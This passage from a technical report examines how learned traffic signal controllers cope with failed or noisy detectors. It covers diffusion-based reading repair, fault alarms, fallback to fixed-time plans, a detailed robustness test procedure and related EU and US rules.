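| 0% | 189 | 304 |
| 10% | 200 | 310 |
| 20% | 199 | 313 |
| 30% | 208 | 313 |
| 40% | 208 | 314 |
| Fixed-time plan | 212 | 333 |

In Gudang, HALight kept about two thirds of its lead over the fixed-time plan with data missing from 40 percent of lanes. In Xiasha, the lead shrank from 23 seconds to 4, with a standard deviation of 28 seconds between tests. The simulation has no yellow light between phases, so changing phase takes no time. A realistic changeover could erase the 4-second lead if HALight changes phase more often than the plan.

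The messages may contribute little. At the 40 percent rate, travel time was only 2 to 3 seconds longer with a similar system that had memory but no messages. When the researchers dropped half of HALight's messages or delayed them by up to five decisions, travel time in Gudang changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. They interpret this as robustness to poor communication, but it could also mean that the controllers barely used the messages. Messages mattered more with HALight's training method, which updates the controllers one after another. Without messages, that method gave a travel time of 392 seconds in Gudang at the 40 percent rate, well above that of the fixed-time plan.

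When junctions lost data from all the lanes in one direction at once, HALight had shorter queues than the two best competing systems at every failure rate tested.

### Rebuilding readings with a diffusion model

*MDRC* puts a repair program between the detectors and an unchanged controller. The program is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to predict random noise that has been added to correct traffic readings. To repair readings, it starts from noisy data and removes the predicted noise step by step. It also uses recent readings and the previous signal phase.

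When some detectors are missing, the program has to keep the good readings while it estimates the rest. It combines the two at every step:

x(known) = √a · r + √(1 − a) · ε

x = m · x(known) + (1 − m) · x(missing)

Here r is the actual reading, ε is random noise, and x(missing) is the network's latest estimate. The mask m is 1 for a working detector and 0 for a failed one. The number a rises from near 0 to near 1 as the repair proceeds. At a = 0.25, for example, a working detector's value is half the reading plus 0.87 times the noise.

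The program adds noise to the correct readings to make them as noisy as the unfinished estimates of the missing ones. The network can then treat the whole set as one noisy traffic state and adjust the missing values to fit the known ones. The program adds noise back and repeats each step several times to improve the fit. Almost no noise remains by the end, so the working detectors' readings come out practically unchanged.

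This only works if the mask is right, and *MDRC* assumes that another system has already flagged the bad data. If a dead detector sends an ordinary zero and nothing flags it, m stays at 1, and the program keeps the false zero and fits its other estimates to it.

*MDRC* cut travel time by an average of 6.77 percent under noise and attacks and 12.75 percent under sensor loss, compared with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based repair method, rather than an unprotected controller. The 12.75 percent figure matches the drop in total travel time over 20 tests with two controllers, a measure that gives the most weight to the most congested tests. If each test counts equally, the average reduction is 9 percent. For a third controller, CoLight, total travel time fell by only 3 percent.

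Under sensor loss, travel time was lower with repair than without it in all 30 tests, which covered three controllers and five traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. The table shows how many tests had longer travel times than a fixed-time plan.

| Missing sensors at each junction | Without repair | With *MDRC* |
|---|---:|---:|
| One approach of four | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two opposite approaches | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

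Repair made the controllers safe to keep running when data from one approach was missing, at least by this measure. With data from two approaches missing, it often helped a lot but still left some junctions badly congested. In one Jinan test, max pressure took 1,210 seconds without repair and 912 with it, compared with 369 for the fixed-time plan.

Repairing the inputs can also make a controller perform worse. Under uniform noise, max pressure was slower with *MDRC* than without it in half of the tests, by up to 14 seconds. Max pressure already tolerates this kind of noise fairly well, so the errors *MDRC* introduces can outweigh those it removes.

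The designers trained the repair program on several cities so that it could adapt to a new one from about 100 samples. Results in unfamiliar cities varied. With data missing from one approach in Jinan, the MPLight controller's time rose from 552 seconds without repair to 563 with the program trained elsewhere, and to 639 after the program had adapted to local samples. On the same streets, the program cut the CoLight controller's time from 343 seconds to 291 without adaptation and 313 with it.

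In one of two trials that used real equipment, half of the 12 recorded detector channels were switched off. *MDRC* estimated the missing values from the other six channels, the four previous readings and the last signal phase. The estimates followed the real traffic much better than the incomplete data did, and local samples improved them further.

The other trial connected four roadside radars, two computers and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79 percent of its one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The researchers timed the repair program separately, at about 28 milliseconds per run. The rest of the system adds about 10 milliseconds, for a total of about 38, which is well within the one-second cycle. The long run is therefore evidence that the hardware and software work together, but it doesn't show that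 repair kept traffic moving through nine hours of faults.

### Why training with faults helped in one study and hurt in another

Rodrigues and Azevedo found that a controller needs to train with failures to withstand them, but Al Rafi and colleagues found that such training often made things worse. Al Rafi and colleagues tested domain randomization, reconstruction and four methods that compress the readings into a form meant to hide the faults. Their reconstruction method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the faulty readings and expands them into an estimate of the correct ones. It had the lowest median loss of any method across all the sensing problems and both learned controllers.

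The results behind that median differ greatly between faults. The table shows the number of cases, out of 40 per fault, in which the DQN did better with a remedy than without one. The last row uses the best of the six methods for each case, chosen after seeing the results.

| Remedy | Noise | Short detection zones | Dead detectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domain randomization | 25 | 28 | 13 |
| Reconstruction | 31 | 32 | 18 |
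| Best of six | 35 | 39 | 22 |

With dead detectors, the best method did worse than no remedy in 17 of 40 cases and tied in one. Eleven of those 17 were among the 13 cases where the unprotected DQN lost less than 50 seconds. When a fault does so little damage, a remedy that changes the whole decision rule can easily do more harm than the fault. In the 17 cases where the unprotected DQN lost more than 200 seconds, the best method did better than no remedy in 14.

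Fault duration probably doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. Detectors stayed dead for the full hour in both the benchmark and the HALight tests, yet HALight still outperformed fixed-time control on average. The controller in the 2019 study also handled a two-hour outage well. Duration may still matter for a controller without memory, because it can't use readings from before the failure.

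The range of failure rates in training is not a convincing explanation either. Domain randomization trained on rates between 10 and 30 percent, but it beat the unprotected DQN on only three of ten networks when tested at 20 percent, compared with four at both 50 and 70 percent. If the training range explained the results, it should have done best at 20 percent.

The mixture of faults in training is a more likely explanation. Every randomized run combined dead detectors with noise and a shortened detection zone, while the test with dead detectors left all other readings exact, so the controller trained on much worse data than it received in the test. Rodrigues and Azevedo, by contrast, trained and tested with the same failure pattern. On Hangzhou's 16 junctions, the randomized DQN lost 552 seconds with 5 percent of detectors dead, while the unprotected one lost 43. So few dead detectors can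 hardly explain such a large loss, so the training itself must have produced a poor controller.

Input design probably also contributed, since the 2019 controller's longest-queue inputs and signal clock could often make up for a dead detector. A controller that depends on separate lane counts lacks this backup unless it also has a memory or a clock. No experiment has changed only the inputs or only the training mixture, so their relative importance is unknown.

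The practical lesson for engineers is to train the controller with the faults expected at the site, at realistic rates, and to keep the original controller for comparison. The benchmark's results may overstate how well the remedies work, because they average only the five best versions of each.

### Detecting a fault

Repair and fallback both depend on detecting the fault. Daily checks like those of California's freeway archive help with scheduling repairs but are far too infrequent for a signal controller that acts every 10 seconds.

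A check for long silences can run continuously, but it needs careful limits. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that none arrives in T hours is

P(silence) = exp(−λT)

For a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 checks, λT, the expected number of arrivals during the silence, has to be about 6.9. That takes 83 seconds in a lane with 300 vehicles an hour, but 35 minutes on a side street with 12. In both cases, a failed detector misses about seven vehicles before the alarm. A single time limit for all lanes would be too slow for busy ones or cause frequent false alarms on quiet ones. The limit also has to be longer than any gap caused by a red light upstream.

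One false alarm per 1,000 checks is still too many. With 16 detectors each checked once a minute, it would produce about one false alarm an hour. If each one switched the junction to a fixed-time plan for 15 minutes, the learned controller would be out of use for about a fifth of the day. Raising λT to 11.5 cuts false alarms to one every four days and lets only four or five more vehicles arrive unnoticed.

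Other detectors can reveal faults that a silence check misses. If a lane's detector counts nothing during a green but the detectors on the road beyond the junction register six cars that no other lane can account for, the lane's detector has probably failed. Comparing these counts over several signal cycles can also expose double counting. Swapped lane labels are harder to find because the total stays correct, but a lane whose queue seems to shrink during red and grow during green is suspicious.

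Bad weather is the hardest case. A camera in snow may report plausible numbers that are wrong in every lane, and the detectors used for comparison may be equally affected. If a camera switches to its fail-safe mode in fog, the learned controller should receive a separate input or alarm, because it could mistake the camera's constant vehicle calls for a full road.

### Falling back on simpler control

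Under conventional control, constant calls and recall make the signal serve a phase in every cycle, so a dead detector doesn't strand drivers. But when the side street is empty, a 10-second green and 5 seconds of changeover waste 15 seconds of a 90-second cycle, or 17 percent.

Without retraining a learned controller, an engineer can add an external rule that forces a green when a phase with a detector flagged as faulty has waited 90 seconds. The engineer can set the length of that green from past traffic counts. A lane that usually carries 240 vehicles an hour will have collected about six in 90 seconds, and they need around 15 seconds to clear. The learned controller keeps running the other phases, although its choices may be less effective because the rule interrupts them.

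If too much data is missing, the whole junction can switch to a fixed-time plan. How much is too much depends on the junction. Let C be the travel time lost by switching after a false alarm, B the time saved by switching after a real fault, and q the probability that the alarm is correct. Switching pays on average if

q > C / (B + C)

The travel times for this calculation come from the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues. All times in the table are in seconds, and the controller is the unprotected DQN.

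| Network | Dead detectors | DQN without fault | DQN with fault | Fixed-time | Switch if q exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 50% | 127 | 2,499 | 183 | 2% |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 50% | 82 | 324 | 133 | 21% |
| Hangzhou, 1 junction | 5% | 114 | 400 | 277 | 57% |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 20% | 83 | 109 | 107 | about 90% |
| Tempe, 1 junction | 50% | 151 | 155 | 198 | never |

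At the single junction in Bullhead City, even a weak suspicion of detector failure justifies switching to the fixed-time plan, because the possible loss is very large. In Tempe, switching would be a mistake even if half the detectors were known to have failed. A rule based only on the number of dead detectors would therefore lead to the wrong choice at one of these junctions. Each row is based on a single simulated run and a crude fixed-time plan, so a city would have to repeat the calculation with its own junction, plan and traffic.

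When one junction switches to a fixed-time plan, the others can stay on learned control. In tests by Mei and colleagues, Hangzhou's average travel time was 337 seconds with one of 16 junctions on a fixed-time plan, compared with 609 seconds when all of them were. In New York, most of learned control's advantage disappeared once a quarter of the junctions used fixed-time plans.

Repairing missing readings also affects whether it is worth switching to a fixed-time plan. In the *MDRC* tests with readings missing from one approach, controllers using repaired readings always beat the fixed-time plan, so switching would have slowed traffic. With readings missing from two opposite approaches, switching would have been better in 6 of 15 tests. None of these tests included false alarms, in which the program would replace good readings with estimates.

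Switching to a fixed-time plan and back can waste green time. A detector loop that fails for three minutes and then works for one, a pattern seen in Oregon, would trigger 30 switches an hour if the system reacted immediately. If each switch wasted 15 seconds of green, the junction would lose 7.5 minutes of it an hour. The junction could also repeatedly lose coordination with neighbouring signals, because a fixed-time plan may need several cycles to get back in step.

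The usual solution is to wait longer before returning to the learned controller than before leaving it. The system might switch to the fixed-time plan after a minute of confirmed faults but switch back only after 15 minutes of clean data. The faulty loop in the example would then cause one switch instead of 30. After a real repair, however, the junction stays on the fixed-time plan for 15 minutes longer than necessary.

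Switching back to the learned controller needs care, because the outage may have left a queue longer than any in its training. The fixed-time plan can clear most of the queue first, while the learned controller runs in the background and an engineer or a program checks its choices before it takes over.

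## A robustness test procedure, step by step

In the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, the same 50 percent failure rate hardly slowed traffic at one junction and almost stopped it at another. Results from other sites are therefore a poor guide, and an agency has to test a learned controller on its own junction with its own detectors. Published studies supply methods for many parts of such a test, and the rest are inferences from the evidence on detector faults.

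| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| List the detectors and what they share | Inferred from field studies of failures |
| Turn field error rates into perturbations | Published for dead loops, inferred for miscounts and weather |
| Vary severity, duration, location and time of day | Published for severity and duration, mostly inferred for the rest |
| Include faults absent from training | Published for stronger faults, inferred for new kinds |
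| Give every controller the same demand and faults | Published, but not with actuated control |
| Include fault detection and fallback | Inferred |
| Replay recorded detector data | Published |
| Run the real signal hardware | Published |
| Log the controller's choices in real bad weather | Inferred |

### From the site's detectors to a list of faults

An engineer starts by listing each detector's lane, zone length and output, such as a count or an occupancy. The list should also give the value the controller receives when the detector fails. This may be zero, a constant call or the last correct reading, and these can lead the controller to opposite decisions.

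The next column records what the detectors share, such as a pole, circuit card, power supply, cable or data link. For cameras, it includes the direction they face, because a low sun blinds only those facing it. It also includes shared cabinet equipment, because California's repair crews often found the fault there.

The engineer then measures how accurate the working detectors are. The Oregon researchers did this by comparing the controller's log with drone video. Short recordings contain too few vehicles for a reliable measurement. If a detector misses 5 percent of vehicles, the margin of error on that rate is about 8 percentage points with a sample of 30 vehicles and about 2 with a sample of 400.

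Converting field data into a simulated fault takes care because the share of time a detector is down differs from the chance that it fails during a run. Suppose a detector works for 200 hours on average and then stays down for 10. It is down 4.8 percent of the time, but the chance that it fails during any given hour is only about 0.5 percent. A tester who draws failures at random would almost never simulate the moment of failure or repair. It is better to force a failure in some runs and a repair in others, then weight the results by how often each event occurs in the field.

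Missed and false calls in rain, snow or fog need their own rates, which feed the joint test of sensing and driving described earlier.

### A worked example with twelve detectors

A junction with four approaches, three lanes on each, and one detector per lane has 12 detectors. That gives 12 cases in which one detector fails and 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 in which two fail. These 78 cases are few enough to test in full, so the tester doesn't have to rely on a random sample that might miss the lane that matters most.

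If each detector is down 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is down is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Exactly one sensor is down 34 percent of the time, exactly two are down 10 percent, and three or more are down 2 percent. Together with the fault-free case, the 78 tests cover the conditions at this junction about 98 percent of the time.

That figure assumes that detectors fail independently, which they don't if they share a cable. Suppose the three detectors on each approach share a cable that is down 1 percent of the time, and individual faults cause the rest of each detector's 5 percent downtime. The chance that at least one detector is down falls slightly, to 41 percent, but the chance that some approach loses all three rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 25.

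A storm can have an even stronger effect. If all twelve detectors are cameras that fail only in storms, and storms blind them all at once 5 percent of the time, each camera is still down 5 percent of the time.

| Cause of failure, with each detector down 5% of the time | At least one down | At least one whole approach down |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent faults | 46% | 0.05% |
| Independent faults and a shared cable per approach | 41% | 4% |
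| A storm that blinds every camera | 5% | 5% |

The tester therefore needs more than a failure rate per detector to design a test. None of the 66 double failures disables every detector on an approach, so the tester has to add the four approach failures and the failure of all twelve detectors. This brings the total to 83 faults, or 84 conditions with the fault-free one. With 30 versions of the traffic for each condition, testing one controller takes 2,520 simulated hours. If one processor simulates an hour of traffic in a minute, the full test takes it 42 hours.

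These numbers apply to one kind of fault. If each detector can be stuck either at zero or on, there are 24 single and 264 double failures. Testing three durations at three times of day would multiply the total by nine. A practical compromise is to test every combination in the busiest hour with detectors that stay dead for the whole run, then vary the duration and time of day for the ten worst combinations. The tester should add some random combinations to this second round, because a lane that hardly matters in the morning may be the busiest one in the evening.

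Faults should also start and end during a run, so that the test includes sudden changes in the readings. A nighttime run with very little traffic tests whether the fault alarm distinguishes a quiet lane from a dead detector.

### Faults the controller has not trained with

A controller should also be tested on faults it did not train with, since real faults will not be limited to those in training. Al Rafi and colleagues set their two highest noise levels and two highest failure rates outside the range that domain randomization used in training. This tests whether a controller can handle higher levels of a familiar fault. To test an unfamiliar fault, the tester has to keep a whole category out of training, such as detectors stuck on, swapped lane labels or late data.

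Nguyen and colleagues use a design for traffic incidents that also suits detector faults. They train one version of a controller with incidents and one without, then test both versions in both conditions. For detectors, this gives four results:

| | Test with working detectors | Test with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | Normal performance | Damage without protection |
| Trained with faults | Cost of protection | Damage with protection |

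Studies of robust training can easily leave out how much it slows traffic when the detectors work. If they work most of the time, a controller that adds a few seconds to each trip on normal days may add more delay over a year than it saves during faults. Suppose that training with faults adds 3 seconds to the average trip when everything works and saves 40 seconds when a fault occurs. It then shortens the average trip overall only if faults are present more than 3 / 43, or about 7 percent, of the time. An agency may still accept a longer average trip if the training prevents very long waits.

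### The same traffic and the same faults for every controller

A fair comparison gives each controller the same vehicles and the same faults. The simplest way is to write the faults to a file before the test, one per line with the detector, fault type, start time and end time, and replay the file for every controller. The program should draw the faults and the traffic from separate sequences of random numbers. Otherwise, adding a fault may also change when the cars arrive.

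Matching also saves computing time. If travel times under two controllers each have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the difference between unmatched runs has a standard deviation of about 42 seconds. When both controllers run on the same traffic, a run that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If their travel times have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference drops to about 19 seconds, and the tester needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

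The comparison should include the junction's current controller, with its detectors failing too, unlike in the 2019 tests by Rodrigues and Azevedo. The same fault, such as a stuck-on loop, can send different data to each controller. The fault file should therefore describe the physical fault, and the software should convert it into the data each controller would receive.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a good way to reproduce the existing control. The researchers connected a traffic simulator to an emulator of the signal controller used in the field and loaded the junctions' own timing plans into it, so the simulated signals behaved like the real ones. This method, called software-in-the-loop testing, avoids the default settings that may have made actuated control look weak in 2019.

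The fixed-time plan used for comparison should be the one the agency would actually fall back on, because a weak plan makes a learned controller appear to tolerate more failed detectors than it does.

### Testing the whole system

Drivers experience the combined result of the detectors, fault alarm, repair program, controller and fallback, so testing one part alone can miss failures in how the parts work together. Chen and colleagues recommend a system-wide view for research on learned signal control in general. *MDRC*'s experiments sent corrupted readings straight to the repair program so that the accuracy of a fault alarm would not affect the results. That suits a study of repair, but an agency also needs to know what happens when the alarm is late or wrong.

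The tester should run the complete system through every fault in the file and through many hours without faults. For each fault, the tester records whether the alarm went off, how long it took, and what the signal did in the meantime. The fault-free hours show how often the system raises a false alarm and how much those alarms delay drivers. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Jiang and colleagues that switches from a learned controller to a cyclic one when the quality of the observations drops. A system like that also needs a test for repeated switching, in which a detector fails and recovers every few minutes.

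The test should also cover the path from the controller to the lights. Of all the problems Al Rafi and colleagues simulated, a delay between the controller's command and the change of lights did the most damage, so an agency that tests only for faulty detectors could miss a larger weakness.

### Measures that reveal a starved approach

Average travel time is the usual score, and a tester should report it, but it can improve while one group of drivers is stranded. Suppose the only detector fails on a small side street that has its own phase at a junction with a main road, and the controller almost stops serving that street. Drivers on the main road then benefit from the extra green time.

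| Approach | Vehicles per hour | Average delay, working detector | Average delay, dead detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main road, northbound | 620 | 40 s | 30 s |
| Main road, southbound | 556 | 40 s | 30 s |
| Side street | 24 | 40 s | 500 s |
| All vehicles | 1,200 | 40 s | 39.4 s |

The average delay falls by 0.6 seconds, although drivers on the side street now wait more than eight minutes. Even the 95th percentile of delay might not reveal the problem, because only 2 percent of the vehicles use that street. The tester should therefore report the delay on the worst approach. Kwesiga and colleagues report delay separately for each movement, which makes cases like this easy to find.

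The longest wait in each run shows whether anyone was stranded. It has to include vehicles that are still waiting when the run ends. If the program records a wait only when a vehicle leaves, a side street that never gets a green will score well because none of its waits are recorded. Pedestrians need the same measure if the simulation includes them.

*A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (Varela, Santos and colleagues, 2021) advises avoiding gridlock during training or dealing with it, for instance by restarting the run or letting the simulator move stuck vehicles elsewhere. In a robustness test, moving stuck vehicles would remove the ones that the fault has trapped. The tester should switch this feature off or count each removal as a failure, and should always report how many vehicles completed their trips.

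Spillback occurs when a queue fills the road and blocks the junction behind it. At 7.6 metres per car, a lane of 200 metres holds about 26 cars. A useful measure is the number of minutes the true queue fills the lane, based on the simulated vehicles rather than the detectors.

Recovery time runs from the end of the fault until the true queues have returned to roughly the level of the matching fault-free run and stayed there for, say, five minutes. The simulation has to continue well after the fault ends, because a long queue can take many minutes to clear.

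Another measure is the failure severity at which fixed-time control starts to outperform the learned controller. On Tempe's 16 junctions, the benchmark's DQN moved traffic faster than the fixed-time plan with 20 percent of detectors dead, but slower with 50 percent, so the crossover lies somewhere between those levels. Linear interpolation puts it at about 26 percent, but this estimate could be wrong because performance can collapse suddenly. Testing more failure levels between 20 and 50 percent would narrow the range.

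The crossing point also depends on the kind of fault. In one of *MDRC*'s Jinan datasets, the fixed-time plan took 428 seconds. At the same nominal noise setting of 3.5, the learned controller CoLight took 317 seconds under Gaussian noise and 483 under uniform noise, although the Gaussian noise had the larger standard deviation. A single severity limit for all faults would therefore be misleading. At the twelve-detector junction, the tester can instead count how many of the 66 double failures make the learned controller slower than the fixed-time plan, and list them.

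Nguyen and colleagues propose a performance degradation index, which divides the change in a measure by its original value:

PDI = (T with disturbance − T without) / T without

If one controller's travel time rises from 100 to 130 seconds and another's from 160 to 176, their indices are 0.30 and 0.10. Drivers are still better off with the first controller, although the second looks more robust. The index helps show how a fault affects one controller, but travel times matter more when choosing between controllers.

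### How many runs are enough

Varela and colleagues point out that most studies of learned signal control report averages without any measure of significance. They recommend many runs with different random seeds, and averages with standard deviations instead of the best result. A confidence interval then shows how precise an average is. For n runs with standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval is

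average ± t · s / √n

where t is about 2.3 for ten runs and approaches 1.96 for large numbers.

In the harshest test by Rodrigues and Azevedo, the interval for the controller trained with dropout is 259 to 303 seconds, which includes actuated control's 300 seconds. Reducing the margin to 10 seconds would take about 40 runs instead of 10.

The number of runs needed also differs between faults. If the spreads that *MDRC* reports for its Jinan tests are standard deviations, ten runs give CoLight's average a margin of error of 3 seconds under Gaussian noise and 54 seconds under uniform noise. Under uniform noise, the low end of the interval is 430 seconds, only 2 seconds above the fixed-time plan's 428. A tester can start with ten runs per fault and add more wherever the interval is too wide to support a decision.

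Random seeds enter a study in two places. One set determines the traffic and the faults in each test run, and another determines how training turns out. Suppose a researcher trains m controllers and tests each of them n times. The uncertainty of the overall average is

√( σ_T² / m + σ_R² / (m · n) )

where σ_T is the standard deviation between trained controllers and σ_R is the standard deviation between runs of the same one. With σ_T = 30 and σ_R = 20 seconds, testing one controller 100 times leaves an uncertainty of 30 seconds. Testing ten controllers ten times each needs the same number of runs and leaves an uncertainty of less than 10.

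Researchers who want to recommend a training method need to test several controllers trained with it, because their claim is about what the method usually produces. An agency about to install one particular controller can focus on testing that one, but it should repeat the test if the supplier retrains the controller.

Even if none of the 83 faults had any effect, about four of the 83 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The worst result in a long list also tends to be exaggerated, because it is partly due to chance. The tester should therefore rerun the worst cases with new seeds and report the second set of results.

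### Choosing the version to test

Training saves many versions of a network, called checkpoints, and the tester has to choose one. Al Rafi and colleagues average the five best, a rule they call deliberately generous. Nguyen and colleagues criticize studies that report the best performance during training. For their own tests, they chose the version with the lowest travel time over ten consecutive training episodes, which at least doesn't use the test results.

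Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the test results can produce an apparent improvement where none exists. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good, and their test results differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The one with the best result will, on average, look 37 seconds faster than it really is.

The test needs three separate sets of traffic and fault scenarios. The developer trains the controller on the first, uses the second to choose the checkpoint and any alarm limits, and never has access to the third. An agency can enforce this by withholding the third set until the developer has delivered the final software. The agency should also write down the pass criteria beforehand. For example, it might require that no vehicle waits longer than four minutes when any single detector fails, and that traffic is no slower than under the fixed-time plan when the controller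 has no detection on an entire approach.

If the controller fails and the supplier improves it, the old test file is no longer secret. The agency then needs a new one.

### Recorded data, real hardware and shadow operation

Recorded detector data contain faults that nobody thought to program into a simulator. The tester feeds the recording to the alarm, the repair program and the controller, and adds further faults at known times. This measures how quickly the alarm detects a fault, how often it goes off when there is no fault, and how many of the controller's choices change, but it can't measure the effect on traffic.

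*MDRC* used one hour of data from a morning peak for this kind of test. Testing an alarm requires a much longer recording that includes quiet nights, holidays and several kinds of weather. False alarms that occur about once every four days will appear only once or twice in a week of data.

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real signal controller runs traffic in a simulator. The simulator sends detector signals to the controller, and the simulated cars respond to the controller's light changes. Unlike software-in-the-loop testing, this includes the timing of the actual equipment. Engineers can unplug a detector card, cut a data link or restart the computer that runs the neural network, and check whether the signal keeps its clearance times and switches to its fallback plan.

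The setup should also test what happens when no decision arrives. In *MDRC*'s nine-hour hardware run with real radars, 69 of 32,388 cycles (0.2 percent) ended without a valid decision. The effect on drivers depends on whether those cycles were scattered or formed a single gap of more than a minute.

Before the controller runs live traffic, it can be tested in shadow mode. It receives data from the junction's detectors, and the system logs its decisions without acting on them while the existing control runs the signal. This adds no risk for drivers, so the test can take place in real snow, fog and heavy rain.

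To evaluate the controller's choices, the agency needs a second source of data that the weather affects less, such as loop detectors alongside the cameras. The software calculates the controller's choice from each source and records when the two differ. Engineers should also record how much each difference matters, since choosing an empty lane over twelve waiting cars does far more harm than choosing a queue of six over a queue of seven. Agreement with the existing signal is a poor score, because a better controller would sometimes choose differently.

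Shadow operation can't measure the travel times that the learned controller would produce, because the traffic responds only to the existing control. A wrong choice in the log never produces the queue it would have caused, and the learned controller makes its next choice from traffic shaped by the existing control. The agency can, however, measure the detector errors during each storm and replay them in the simulator, where the learned controller's choices do affect the traffic.

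Severe weather is rare, so the trial may have to last years. If a system gets through ten snowy days without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent per snowy day, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 snowy days without a serious failure. Running the trial at several junctions adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same storm affects all of them.

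### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk AI systems. This category includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Whether it covers a learned signal controller depends on the meaning of "safety component".

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 suggest that a learned traffic signal controller is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists the guidelines' examples of high-risk systems, including one that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. Another example is a control system that can give some road users priority, for which the listed dangers include gridlock, blocked ambulances and accidents at busy junctions. Software that only analyses traffic, without directly triggering changes,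 is not high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. The Commission notes that the examples may change.

The draft also predates an amendment that narrowed the definition. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems that solely optimize performance don't have one. A supplier could therefore argue that its controller only reduces delay, and that the clearance times and the conflict monitor handle safety. The transport association ERTICO (2023) made the related argument that the risk of AI in traffic management depends on which actions it can trigger.

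But the amended Act has a second test in Article 6(1b), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026): a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that holds a red light so long that drivers run it, or that ends a green while a pedestrian is still crossing, could meet this test. A learned controller that directly runs a signal is therefore probably high-risk, but this will not be settled until the Commission publishes its final guidelines or a court decides.

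The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 15 of the Act, which the amendment left unchanged, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. This duty covers a dead detector. The Act doesn't specify a failure rate that a controller must withstand or a particular test.

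Technical standards should eventually provide the details, and a system that conforms to them will be presumed to meet the law. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Until the others appear, a provider has to design its own robustness test and justify it in the technical documentation.

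The amended Act may also make the first step easier, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A developer could use this agreement to find out a camera's error rates in fog and what it sends when it enters fail-safe mode.

### Equipment standards and contracts in the United States

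Al Rafi and colleagues cite NEMA TS 2-2021 for the phase plans that American agencies use. This National Electrical Manufacturers Association standard for traffic controller assemblies covers the signal equipment and its interfaces. A compliant controller can still control signals poorly when a detector falsely reads zero, so it also needs a robustness test.

Rules about which signal phases may follow one another affect the test. When Al Rafi and colleagues enforced the usual American rules, some versions of them ruled out about 43 percent of the phase changes a controller could otherwise make. A supplier's results from a simulator without these rules may not hold at an American junction.

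An agency can write the missing requirements into its purchase contract. For the detectors, it could adopt the Oregon check against video, with its 10 percent limit, and require that check in rain and darkness as well as in good weather. For the controller, the contract could specify the pass marks for the secret fault file, the longest time the system may take to switch to its fallback plan, and a new test after every retraining. It should also give the agency the right to the raw detector logs, since engineers need them to tell whether the traffic, the detectors or the controller caused a long queue.
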